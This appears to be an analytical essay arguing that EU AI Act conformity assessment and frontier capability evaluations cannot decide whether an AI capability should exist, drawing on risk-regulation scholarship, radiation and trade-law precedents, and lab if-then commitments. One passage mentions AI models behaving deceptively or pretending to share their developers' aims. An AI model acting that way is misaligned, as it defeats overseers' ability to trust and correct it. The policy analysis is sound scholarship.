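# Why compliance testing cannot settle whether an AI capability should exist

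## What compliance tests check and what they take as given

Compliance testing checks a product, service or organisation against requirements set in advance. Engineers and inspectors have long done this for lifts, toys and medical devices. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends it to artificial intelligence. Companies that develop advanced AI models also run related checks on their own products, such as measuring whether a model can find software flaws unaided.

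Either kind of check can show whether a system meets its requirements, but not whether a system of that kind should exist. The choice whether to have or permit a kind of system at all is the prior decision, and every set of requirements presupposes some answer to it. For example, an engineer can measure how often software that ranks job applicants passes over qualified people, and whether it does so more often to women than to men. A legislature cannot determine from those figures whether employers ought to sort applicants by machine, although anyone who writes requirements for such software has already assumed that they may.

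The prior decision can concern a capability or a practice. A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A practice is a way of supplying or using an AI system, defined by its purpose and setting. For example, ranking applicants for an employer is a practice that uses the capability to compare one text with another, as do many other practices.

### Conformity assessment

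The formal name for checking against requirements is conformity assessment. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC maintain the field's vocabulary, and their *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the term as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated". It can be detailed or general, and it can come from a regulation, a standard or a technical specification. In an audit, which is one type of conformity assessment, the requirements have to be in place before the auditor begins.

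Under the definition, an assessor can find that a system fails the requirements, but not that the requirements were wrong or that no requirements could make the system acceptable.

An assessment is first-party when the product's maker does it, second-party when a buyer or someone else with a user's interest in the product does it, and third-party when the assessing body is independent of the maker and has no such interest.

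### The procedure in the EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts systems into tiers by risk, which *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) draws as a pyramid. At the top are a few practices that the Act prohibits, such as social scoring. Next come high-risk systems, which companies may sell if the systems meet a set of requirements. Chatbots and similar systems only have to meet transparency requirements, and the rest face no restrictions. Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*), so a prohibited practice has no assessment to pass, however well the system performs.

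The provider first classifies the AI system. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* starts from the intended purpose as the provider specifies it. The Commission's text of *Article 3* ties that purpose to the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

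An AI system can be high-risk under *Article 6* in two ways. The first covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, under existing EU product law, if that law already requires a third-party assessment. The second covers AI used in the areas listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. A provider in a listed area can still conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document that conclusion and register the system. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so the applicant-ranking software is very probably high-risk. The Commission was due to issue guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft that summer, open for comment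 until 23 July.

Under the product route, whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends partly on decisions made in older product law. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, give the example of custom-made medical software that informs diagnoses on which a life may depend. EU device law does not require an outside assessor for custom-made devices, except for certain implants, so this route does not make the AI in such software high-risk. Legislators wrote that exemption for medical devices, but the AI Act also uses it to classify AI.

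A high-risk system must satisfy Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logging, information for the organisations that deploy the system, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 9, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them as far as is technically feasible. The risk that remains after the safeguards must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose.

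Paragraph 3 of the same article limits its scope to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. That includes a hiring tool's error rate, but arguably not the risk that most employers in a country will come to screen people with the same software, because no single provider can prevent that through design.

These requirements are general, so the figures have to come from elsewhere. Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, EU product legislation has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. The Commission monitors the work but, according to its *General FAQ*, does not draft them. Under Article 40 of the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers.

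The standards for AI are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites this delay in postponing the high-risk duties. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, so although the procedure is law, no provider has to complete it yet.

Who does the checking depends on the kind of system, under *Article 43*:

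| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, harmonised standards or common specifications applied in full | The provider itself or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, otherwise | A notified body |
| Other Annex III areas, including employment | The provider itself |
| AI in products under EU product law | Whoever the existing procedure for that product names |

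A notified body is an outside assessor designated by a national authority. It examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have objected that these assessors are private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess.

*Annex VI*, reproduced on the website Springlex, requires a provider that assesses itself to verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, examine its documentation against the requirements, and verify that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation.

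If the system passes the assessment, the provider draws up a declaration of conformity stating that it meets the requirements, as *Article 47* requires, and then affixes the CE mark. The mark also limits what governments may do. *Recital 129*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition, says that marked systems should "move freely within the internal market" and that member states should not unjustifiably obstruct them. A government uneasy about machines ranking applicants would have to justify any barrier it raised. If the provider later modifies the system substantially, it has to repeat the assessment.

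The European Parliament and the Council settled whether employers should use ranking software when they listed recruitment as a high-risk area rather than a prohibited practice. Nobody considers that question at any step of this procedure.

### Capability evaluation

The Act's procedure depends on an intended purpose, but a general-purpose AI model can serve many. For such models, developers and regulators rely more on capability evaluation, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) describes as a study of what AI systems can and cannot do. The evaluator picks a capability, such as legal reasoning or deception, and turns it into a task with specified inputs and expected outputs. A particular version of the system then attempts the task under recorded conditions, including the tools and computing budget available to it. A metric converts the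 result into a score, which is compared with a baseline such as another system's score. The framework excludes studies of what happens to people once a system is in use.

The resemblance to conformity assessment is clearest where a developer has adopted a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, described in advance, at which the developer says it will add safeguards or stop. Both involve measuring a property and comparing it with a preset level. But a provider wants its system to reach the accuracy a standard requires, while a developer has reason for alarm if its model reaches a threshold for cyberattack.

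Legislators enacted the requirements for high-risk systems, but capability thresholds are usually not set by law. The developer often sets the threshold, runs the evaluation and decides how to respond to the result. The test methods also differ. Kuch and Kirmes's *AI Certification* distinguishes the tests that providers run during development from those fit for conformity assessment, which need procedures that standards bodies have agreed internationally and that different assessors can reproduce.

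EU law has begun to narrow the first difference. Serban and colleagues list model evaluation among the legal duties of providers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", but they list no level of ability above which a model becomes unlawful. Article 3 defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

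### Three gaps between a result and a decision

The normative gap is the difference between measuring something and judging whether it is acceptable. Suppose testers find that the ranking software rejects qualified women three percentage points more often than qualified men. Even if the figure is exact and reproducible, it does not settle whether a three-point difference is tolerable, or whether any difference would be. Kuch and Kirmes, writing as accreditors who want AI certification to work, note that assessors lack an agreed threshold for acceptable bias in a dataset and for calling a model "robust". A standards committee could set these thresholds, but it would be making a value judgement or adopting someone else's, and who should make such judgements is itself disputed.

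The timing gap exists because a test needs something to test. Some checking can begin on paper, since ISO/IEC's examples of what an assessor may examine include a project and a design. But Article 9 requires only that testing be done before a system goes on the market, and the Act mostly exempts research and development up to that point, apart from trials in real-world conditions. Capability evaluators face the same constraint. Carro and colleagues want each result to identify the system by name and version, so the system must already exist. By the time the result arrives, the developer already has the capability. Some evaluations aim to predict what future models will do, but how far to rely on those forecasts is disputed.

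Compliance testers lack the authority to ban a whole category of system. A notified body can reject a particular system, and where the law requires its involvement, that system cannot carry the CE mark without a positive assessment. But it has no mandate to refuse all applicant-ranking software, even if every assessor on its staff thinks such software is a mistake. The European Union's legislators had to pass an amendment to add to the list of prohibited practices in 2026. An evaluation team inside an AI company has even less power. It may persuade its employer to hold back a model, but it has no say over what a rival builds.

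Closing one gap can leave the others open. For example, if a parliament set a maximum error rate in law, assessors would still examine finished systems one at a time.

### Existence, possession, release and use

A ban can restrict a capability in several ways. A ban on existence forbids anyone to create it, for instance by training a model that would have it. A ban on possession forbids anyone to hold such a model or a copy of its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), whether or not they trained it. A ban on release allows the developer to keep the model but not supply it to others. A ban on use forbids certain acts but not the system itself.

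One prohibition that the European Union added to the AI Act in 2026 treats developing a capability, marketing a system and using it differently. Since 2 December 2026, the prohibition has applied to AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Legislators wrote in the preamble that it "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. A provider may not market a system intended to produce the prohibited images. It also may not market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces them, unless reasonable and adequate safeguards are in place. A business that uses AI breaks the ban only if it sets out to make such images.

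The same ability is thus lawful to develop, lawful to release on conditions, and unlawful to use for one purpose. The ban also contains its own compliance test, because whether a provider has broken it can depend on whether the provider's safeguards were adequate.

A test before release can inform a decision about whether to release or use an AI capability, but it comes too late to inform a decision about whether the capability should exist, unless the aim is to undo what someone has already built.

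### Four positions

People who accept that the two questions differ still disagree about which to answer first. Some think an authorized public body should first decide whether a capability or practice may exist, and that testing should then govern how safely people carry out whatever it allows. Others would set capability thresholds in advance and use test results to determine when a developer must add safeguards or stop. A third group would regulate particular uses rather than capabilities, and revise the rules as evidence comes in from deployed systems. A fourth would prohibit the most advanced systems now and lift the ban only once their developers have shown them to be safe and the public has consented.

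## The case for deciding first and testing afterwards

People who want a public body to decide on a capability or practice before testers get to work can put their case as a short argument:

1. A compliance test compares a system with requirements.
2. Requirements presuppose a purpose for the system and a level of harm that is acceptable in pursuing it.
3. No test result supplies the purpose or the acceptable level.
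4. So a pass cannot show that the system should exist.

Premise 1 restates the definition of conformity assessment. Premise 2 holds for the applicant-ranking software, whose requirements are based on the assumption that employers may rank people by machine. The premise applies less clearly to capability thresholds, because an evaluator can measure a model's skill at cyberattack without knowing what anyone wants the model for. Still, a developer that chooses one threshold over a lower one has accepted every model that falls between the two, presumably because it thinks such models are worth having.

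Premise 3 applies the point, usually credited to the philosopher David Hume, that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be. A pass establishes that the system may go ahead if its purpose is good and the level of harm is acceptable. Anyone who relies on the pass has to defend those two conditions on other grounds.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that someone must use something other than a test to decide whether a capability should exist. To show that this decision must come before testing, the writers who hold this view also need reasons to think that testing first does damage, and they offer several.

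### What risk regulation takes for granted

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), compared laws and proposals including the EU's draft AI Act and data protection regulation, and bills in the US Congress and Washington State. Lawmakers had converged on risk regulation, which usually means measuring harms, reducing them and largely accepting what remains in exchange for economic and social benefits. Kaminski argues that anyone who chooses risk regulation has already taken a position, because it typically assumes that people will adopt the technology despite its harms. *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a shorter version for the website Lawfare, describes this position as a choice "to develop and use AI systems in the first place".

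Kaminski calls risk regulation "techno-correctionist", a term borrowed from another legal scholar, Jessica Eaglin. People who take this approach try to fix a technology so that it can be used, and rarely ask whether it would be better not to use it at all. The comparison of laws partly supports this. Only the draft AI Act, the Washington bill and arguably the data protection regulation contained any bans, and none of the texts set up a true licensing regime, in which a system stays off the market until an authority approves it.

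But risk regulation need not work this way, as Kaminski acknowledges. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both forbid general use of a medicine or reactor until they judge it safe enough. Kaminski therefore directs the criticism at the lighter version that lawmakers have chosen for AI, and even that version "may be a good-enough fit" in many ways. Drug approval is consistent with the four-step argument. A drug that passes its trials goes on sale because legislators had already decided that society wants medicines that are safe and effective.

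The political theorist Langdon Winner made a related argument about pollution and nuclear power earlier, in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986). He contrasts the words "hazard" and "risk". If there is a deep pit beside the path children take to school, people call it a hazard and fill it or fence it. They respond differently to a "risk", because investors and gamblers take risks willingly in the hope of gain. A campaigner who agrees to discuss a factory's emissions as a risk has tacitly accepted that the emissions must be "judged in light of some good" that the factory brings, and that the campaigner shares in that good. Winner concludes that some interests can expect to lose the risk debate "by the very act of entering".

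Part of the reason is the standard of proof. Winner cites a study by the geneticist Dante Picciano of residents near Love Canal, an abandoned chemical dump in New York State. Picciano reported that the chemicals might well explain much of the residents' chromosome damage, but urged prudence because the study had no contemporary control group. Winner observes that the research had to be scrupulous even though the dumping may have been reckless. If policymakers adopt the usual scientific standard, under which a finding may have only a 5% chance of being wrong, then a suspect practice is treated as harmless until someone proves otherwise. Estimates of cost and benefit also give grounds for delay.

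Winner would keep the concept of risk for cases such as the fear that organisms altered with recombinant DNA might escape from a laboratory, where the uncertainty was great enough to justify the word. But Winner worried that people would apply the same frame to human genetic engineering, and that authorities would quickly approve each new genetic configuration unless critics could show a substantial, quantifiable risk. Anyone who reasons this way treats the absence of a measured danger as permission, which is the inference that the four-step argument rules out.

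Winner gives examples of campaigners losing by entering such debates, but he doesn't count how often it happens. Some of the history in his chapter is evidence against the claim. Upton Sinclair wrote dozens of books against capitalism, but the one that changed American law was *The Jungle*, which alarmed readers about unhealthy conditions in the Chicago stockyards. Winner would reply that Sinclair described a hazard, not a risk. Even so, people who insist on arguing about whether an industry should exist may give up their best means of restraining it.

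### Repairs that help a system spread

Another reason for deciding early is that testing leads to repairs, and repairs can make a system more widely used. In the LPE Project's *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale divides critics of algorithms into two waves. The first looks for flaws in existing systems and tries to correct them, while the second asks whether anyone should use the systems at all and, if so, who gets to govern them.

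Facial recognition shows how the two can conflict. First-wave researchers found that many systems recognised minority faces poorly, and they worked to raise the success rates to match those for the majority. Second-wave critics asked why anyone would want that if police and governments often use the systems for oppression. Researchers may add more minority faces to the databases to lower error rates, but to someone who thinks the technology oppressive, this is "predatory inclusion" because it exposes more people to the system. Commercial pressure favours improving the systems' accuracy. In *Odd Numbers*, another essay, published in Real Life, Pasquale writes that investors want assurance that a company's products will spread, and that this expectation has let companies and researchers sidestep the larger debates.

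Lending apps pose the same problem. An auditor can check whether an app's credit scores treat different groups of borrowers alike. Kevin Donovan and Emma Park, whose research Pasquale quotes in his LPE Project essay, report that some app loans in Kenya cost as much as 100% a year and that newspapers linked mobile lending to domestic violence and suicide. An app could pass the audit and still offer such loans to every group equally.

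Pasquale's evidence better supports asking both questions than asking them in a fixed order. Pasquale calls the two waves largely complementary. First-wave audits made the public aware of AI's limits, and second-wave resistance slowed deployment enough to give reformers time to work. Pasquale expects later clashes between those who want to fix the computational evaluation of people and those who are open to ending it.

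### A monstrous system that passes

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) describes an invented system that passes every check and is plainly intolerable. The satire is written as a conference paper about a fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that turns old people into food. An algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, a computer vision system picks out those who look older than 60, and drones collect them. Keyes, Hutson and Durbin pose as researchers who advise the company and check the system against a popular framework under which an ethical algorithm is fair, accountable and transparent.

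To check fairness, they run the algorithm on 900 images and find that it selects white men far more often than most other groups. The company's engineers respond by collecting data on 3,000 more potential victims, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour, and adding it to the model. The rates then even out, as a few of the thirty groups in the paper show:

| Group | Selected before the audit | Selected after it |
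|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| White cisgender women | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| African-American cisgender women | 11.2% | 51.1% |
| Latino transgender men | 3.3% | 47.3% |
| Hawaiian and Pacific Islander non-binary people | 0.7% | 47.0% |

The algorithm becomes fairer by selecting more people. White men are exactly as likely to die as before, while every other group is more likely to die. The simple average of the selection rates for all thirty groups rises from 9% to about 50%.

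For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to say whether the selection was correct, and connects anyone who objects to a human operator. Relatives have 30 days to appeal. The company cannot bring the dead back, so it offers those who win another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone recites every variable behind the decision, including the number of Christmas cards received from relatives. Members of the public can also try the model on a website with their own photographs.

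Near the end, Keyes and colleagues imagine critics who object that the framework treats moral problems as matters of data and deployment and "ignores whether murdering the elderly might be morally obscene in principle". The same critics accuse the researchers of giving the company scientific approval. That accusation is another reason to decide first, since an audit can make a practice look respectable before anyone has agreed to it.

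A defender of testing could correctly answer that the checklist was too short. If the framework had included a rule against killing people, the company would have failed. Even the AI Act's risk-management duty, which covers health and fundamental rights, should have caught the practice. But this supports premise 2, because whoever writes "must not kill" into the requirements has decided that no supply of food could justify the practice, and the tester applies that decision.

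The satire has a different weakness. Readers already know what they think about eating grandparents, so the example can show that passing a compliance test is not enough, but it gives no method for cases where people disagree, such as machine ranking of job applicants. A later satire, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), comes closer to addressing such disagreement. It proposes a language model that selects victims according to the values of the society it serves, so one society might choose the elderly and another women or immigrants. The model can match every society's preferences without making the practice any more defensible.

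### Fields that already put the decision first

Radiation protection doctrine puts the decision before the testing. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations underlie much national law, lists three principles. The first is justification, which requires that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation "should do more good than harm". The second is optimisation, which means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and societal factors. The third is to limit individual doses. Under these principles, a clinic could not defend a pointless X-ray by showing that the dose was tiny.

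Practitioners read the list as a sequence. According to the International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA), an exposure must first be shown to be justified, and optimisation starts from there. In *Justification of Radiological Protection*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, a diagram shows benefits being weighed against risks, with two possible outcomes, "Adopt" and "Do not adopt". A 2013 European directive made the principles binding, and its chapter on the *System of Radiation Protection* sets out justification before optimisation. Article 19 requires member states to ensure that new types of practice are justified before they are adopted.

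Deciding first still requires measurement, because nobody can weigh benefit against harm without some estimate of the dose and what it does to people. The weighing is also difficult. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warns that "good" and "harm" are subjective, and that decisions on justification have to consider economic, social and environmental factors outside radiation protection. Radiation experts agree that justification comes first, but as recently as 2023 an ICRP task group was still working out what "do more good than harm" means in society today and on what basis to judge it.

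Trade law separates a goal from the measure that serves it. Australia banned imports of fresh, chilled and frozen salmon to keep out fish diseases, and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization. The panel that first heard the case inferred how much protection Australia wanted from how much its measures achieved. In its 1998 report, the WTO Appellate Body called this a mistake. A complete ban implies that no risk is acceptable, but Australia had said it would accept a very low level of risk. Under the treaty on food safety and animal and plant health, the level of protection is an objective, and the measure is the instrument for achieving it. Choosing the level is a "prerogative of the Member concerned", and that choice "logically precedes" the choice of measure.

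The treaty does not explicitly oblige governments to state a level, but the Appellate Body found the duty implicit. The level need not be numerical, but it must be precise enough for others to apply. If a government does not state one that precisely, a panel may infer it from the measure. By analogy, a legislature that writes requirements for applicant-ranking software without debating how much unfairness it will tolerate has still made a choice, which others can infer from the requirements.

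Australia still lost, because it had not done a proper risk assessment for the salmon and because it admitted herring for bait and live ornamental fish on easier terms, although the evidence suggested that these were at least as dangerous. It had the right to set the level, but it still had to produce evidence and treat similar risks alike.

The EU's courts have distinguished political from scientific responsibility. In 1998 the Council, made up of national ministers, withdrew permission to add the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed because it feared that resistance would spread from animals to people. An EU scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not show an immediate risk to public health. Pfizer was then the world's only producer of the drug, according to *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the case. The company sued, and the Court of First Instance rejected all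 its claims in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002).

The Court of First Instance reasoned that public authorities must keep two tasks separate. They first decide what level of risk is unacceptable for society, which is a political responsibility, and then have experts assess the risk scientifically. Members of a scientific committee have scientific legitimacy, but they are neither elected nor accountable to a parliament, so their opinion cannot bind the institutions that answer to one. The court allowed those institutions to act before the danger is certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. They need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and if they depart from their own committee's opinion, they must give reasons of comparable scientific weight.

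These precedents do not equally support deciding first. The salmon and Pfizer rulings concern how much harm a government will accept, which is only half of what requirements presuppose under premise 2. Neither ruling required anyone to show that farmed animals should receive antibiotics or that people need imported salmon. Only the justification principle requires a judgment about whether an activity is worth having. In all three fields, the deciding authority needs evidence. The precedents therefore support a political decision that governs the testing, but not one made before looking at the facts.

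### Results that change the question

Purposes and values change while testers work, although Premise 3 can sound as if they stay fixed. The American philosopher John Dewey argued that people revise their ends as they learn what the means involve, and audits of AI have had that effect. Someone who reads that facial recognition misidentifies minorities may go on to ask what the police want it for. Pasquale's first wave helped prepare the public for the second, so test results can influence the prior decision.

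An error rate can prompt people to reconsider whether an AI capability should exist, but testing alone doesn't settle the question, because they still need a view of what matters to reach a different conclusion. After reading the same audit of ranking software, one person may ask for better training data and another for a ban.

It matters who reads the test results and what they can change. In the mulching satire, a woman selected to be turned into slurry tells the researchers that there ought to be an investigation, and a man the algorithm spared says he had never heard of the programme. The company's executives, delighted with the publicity, have all the information they would need to abandon the business, but they are only looking for ways to run it better. The European radiation directive handles this more sensibly. Under Article 19, member states must also consider reviewing the justification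 of an existing type of practice when important new evidence appears about its effectiveness or consequences. An authority can therefore decide before testing and still commit itself to reviewing that decision.

### What a failed test can settle

The four-step argument covers only passes. A failure can be enough to rule a system out, because meeting a requirement can be necessary for a system to deserve a place without being sufficient. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), argue that debates about AI ethics and policy too often assume that the products work, when many do not. Some attempt tasks that are impossible in principle or in practice, while others are badly engineered, break down after deployment or never had the abilities their sellers advertised.

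If the only reason to have applicant-ranking software is that it finds qualified people, and a test shows that it does no better than drawing lots, employers gain nothing from it that could offset its drawbacks. A legislature could then refuse to allow it without settling whether ranking people by machine is degrading. The same reasoning applies to software that claims to detect criminal tendencies in a face. The EU cited doubts about whether the technology works as one of its reasons for banning emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

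Some failures do not settle whether a technology should exist. Winner's history of technology gives two examples. When several British Comet jets crashed in the 1950s, investigators traced the crashes to a weakness in the aluminium body, and the manufacturer redesigned the aircraft. Nobody concluded that passenger jets should not exist. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, was in Winner's phrase "ultimately judged not a tool, but a menace". But that judgement applied to one use of the drug, and in 1998 the United States approved it, under strict controls, for a complication of leprosy. A failure settles whether a system should exist only if the fault cannot be repaired and the system has no other worthwhile purpose.

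People may also want a system for reasons other than its accuracy. Defenders of the polygraph have long argued that it is useful because suspects confess when they believe it works. Evidence that it detects lies badly does not refute this argument. Here too, someone has to decide before testing whether frightening people into confessing is an acceptable purpose.

Opponents who rely on a failure risk losing their argument if the failure is fixed or never occurs. Winner asked environmentalists who based their whole case on a coming catastrophe whether they would have to apologise and fall silent if new data showed that the emergency was not what they had said. The same could happen to anyone who opposes facial recognition only because it misidentifies Black people. Once engineers have fixed the error rates, that opponent has no objection left, even though a more accurate system may be a more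 effective tool of surveillance.

Passing a compliance test therefore never establishes that a system should exist. Failing one can sometimes establish that it should not, because a test can show that a system cannot do the one thing that would have justified it. This exception does not cover dangerous capabilities. An AI model that reaches its developer's threshold for cyberattack fails the developer's test because it works well. Its skill at finding software flaws is also valuable to the people who repair them, so nobody can dismiss the model as useless. Whether reaching the threshold should stop its development depends on what the developer or a public authority has committed to do.

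## The case for letting test results trigger the decision

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises in advance to put certain safeguards in place if a model turns out to have a certain ability, and to delay developing or releasing the model if those safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped the evaluation nonprofit METR develop the idea in 2023, argued for such commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The "if" is usually a capability threshold, so a test result determines when the promise takes effect.

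### Why commit in advance

Karnofsky's main argument is that people who disagree about when a risk will arrive can still agree on a rule that requires safeguards once a model has the dangerous ability. People differ sharply over how soon an AI model could coach a novice through making a biological weapon. Those who think it imminent want strong safeguards now, while those who think it may never happen see such safeguards as expensive and unnecessary. Both groups can accept the rule because the first expects it to require safeguards soon, and the second expects it to require little beyond the tests.

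A promise made in advance is also harder to weaken. Once a company has finished a model, it has a strong incentive to conclude that the risks are acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that setting the limit beforehand can prevent this motivated reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, adds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that without thresholds, companies may make safety decisions ad hoc.

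*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes promises people might have made in 2020, such as pausing development if AI models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. It argues that companies should pause now because models have done such things or come close. But nobody wrote such a promise down at the time, so it doesn't bind any company, and a company can always deny that it would have made it.

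In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made a written promise of this kind, and others joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to state the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached them. According to the UK government, the companies agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

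By December 2025 twelve companies had published policies along these lines, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. All twelve described safeguards for releasing a model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The companies were most often concerned about models' ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and automate AI research.

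### How developers build a threshold

A developer starts with a threat scenario. Analysts either take a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might contribute to it, or take an AI ability and ask how someone might misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) recommends this analysis for harms that are severe, credible, and sudden or irreversible, and that the model makes more likely than existing tools such as search engines do. In Karnofsky's scenario, an AI model takes the place of a human expert on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could make such weapons.

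The analysts then describe the ability that would make the scenario possible, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. His example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of success, say more than 10%. The person would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

Nobody can test for that ability directly, because the experiment would involve making and releasing a weapon. Evaluators use proxies instead. They can ask volunteers to do comparable laboratory work using a harmless substitute, with and without the model's help. They can also have an expert play the part of a future AI model, see where volunteers most need advice, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. The cheapest proxy is a set of questions about chemistry and biology.

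A quick test of this kind is easier than the real task, so failing it is more informative than passing it. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but one that answers them well may still be useless to someone at a laboratory bench. But a failure is informative only if the evaluators tried hard to get the best from the model, since better prompts, further training or extra tools can bring out abilities that a first attempt missed.

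For that reason the developer adds a safety margin and acts when tests suggest the ability is near, without waiting for proof that it is present. OpenAI, for example, said in its policy that it regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model might do in the real world.

In Karnofsky's example, the developer may then release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and may keep it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither release nor even store the model. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, required safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development as well at the "Critical" level.

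Finally, a person or committee must judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards are in place is low enough. At OpenAI, an internal safety group made recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee made the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". Google DeepMind left this decision to an "appropriate governance function".

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

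Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to say which risks would be intolerable, but most described capabilities instead, which the commitments allowed. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of the UK nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

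The risk from a given ability depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared. A model's advice on making a weapon would be less dangerous, for example, if suppliers screened every order for the necessary materials.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend working backwards from risk to ability. A company or regulator first states how much risk it will accept. Analysts then map the paths from a model's abilities to the harm, and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. The developer mostly relies on this threshold day to day, because evaluators can measure abilities far more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Until those estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds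 to inform decisions but not determine them.

In an invented example, a country has a 2.0% chance each year of a cyberattack that shuts its hospitals for a week, and releasing a new AI model would raise that chance to 2.6%. The risk threshold permits an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points. The model would add 0.6, so the developer may not release it until safeguards bring the yearly chance down to 2.5% or less.

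Analysts can estimate the 2.0% from past attacks and intelligence about likely attackers, and the 2.6% from capability evaluations and a judgement about who would use the model and how. But they cannot determine by testing the model whether the limit should be 0.5 points. If the limit were 0.7 points, the model could be released on the same evidence.

| Chance before release | Chance after release | Increase | Permitted increase | Result |
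|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.6% | 0.6 points | 0.5 points | Add safeguards or stop |
| 2.0% | 2.6% | 0.6 points | 0.7 points | Release |
| 2.4%, because a rival has released a similar model | 2.6% | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | Release |

The last row shows that someone also has to choose the baseline. If developers count only what each new model adds to the risk from models already available, five developers could each add 0.4 points. None would exceed the limit, but the yearly chance would double from 2.0% to 4.0%. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". If the baseline were fixed at 2.0%, the second model would already fail. But a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while careless ones carried on. The Forum reports that its members have not settled on one approach.

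Koessler and colleagues also point out that a limit on harm within twelve months would miss a weapon that takes several years to develop. They say the limit should be stated in percentage points, as in the example, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Regulators in other industries have set the permitted level of risk mainly by looking at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, copying the limits used elsewhere, or weighing costs against benefits. The resulting limits differ enormously. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that a British regulator of dangerous goods in transit accepted a yearly likelihood of 1 in a million, while a Swiss regulator of fixed installations and tunnels accepted only 1 in 100 billion. Some of that gap may reflect differences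 between the activities, but better measurement alone would not close it.

AI developers have mostly not stated a numerical limit on the risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's policy 16% for setting a risk tolerance. The policy earned partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it did not say how likely such harm would have to be before the company stopped. OpenAI also had no agreed figure to adopt. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the lack of widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable as a persistent challenge.

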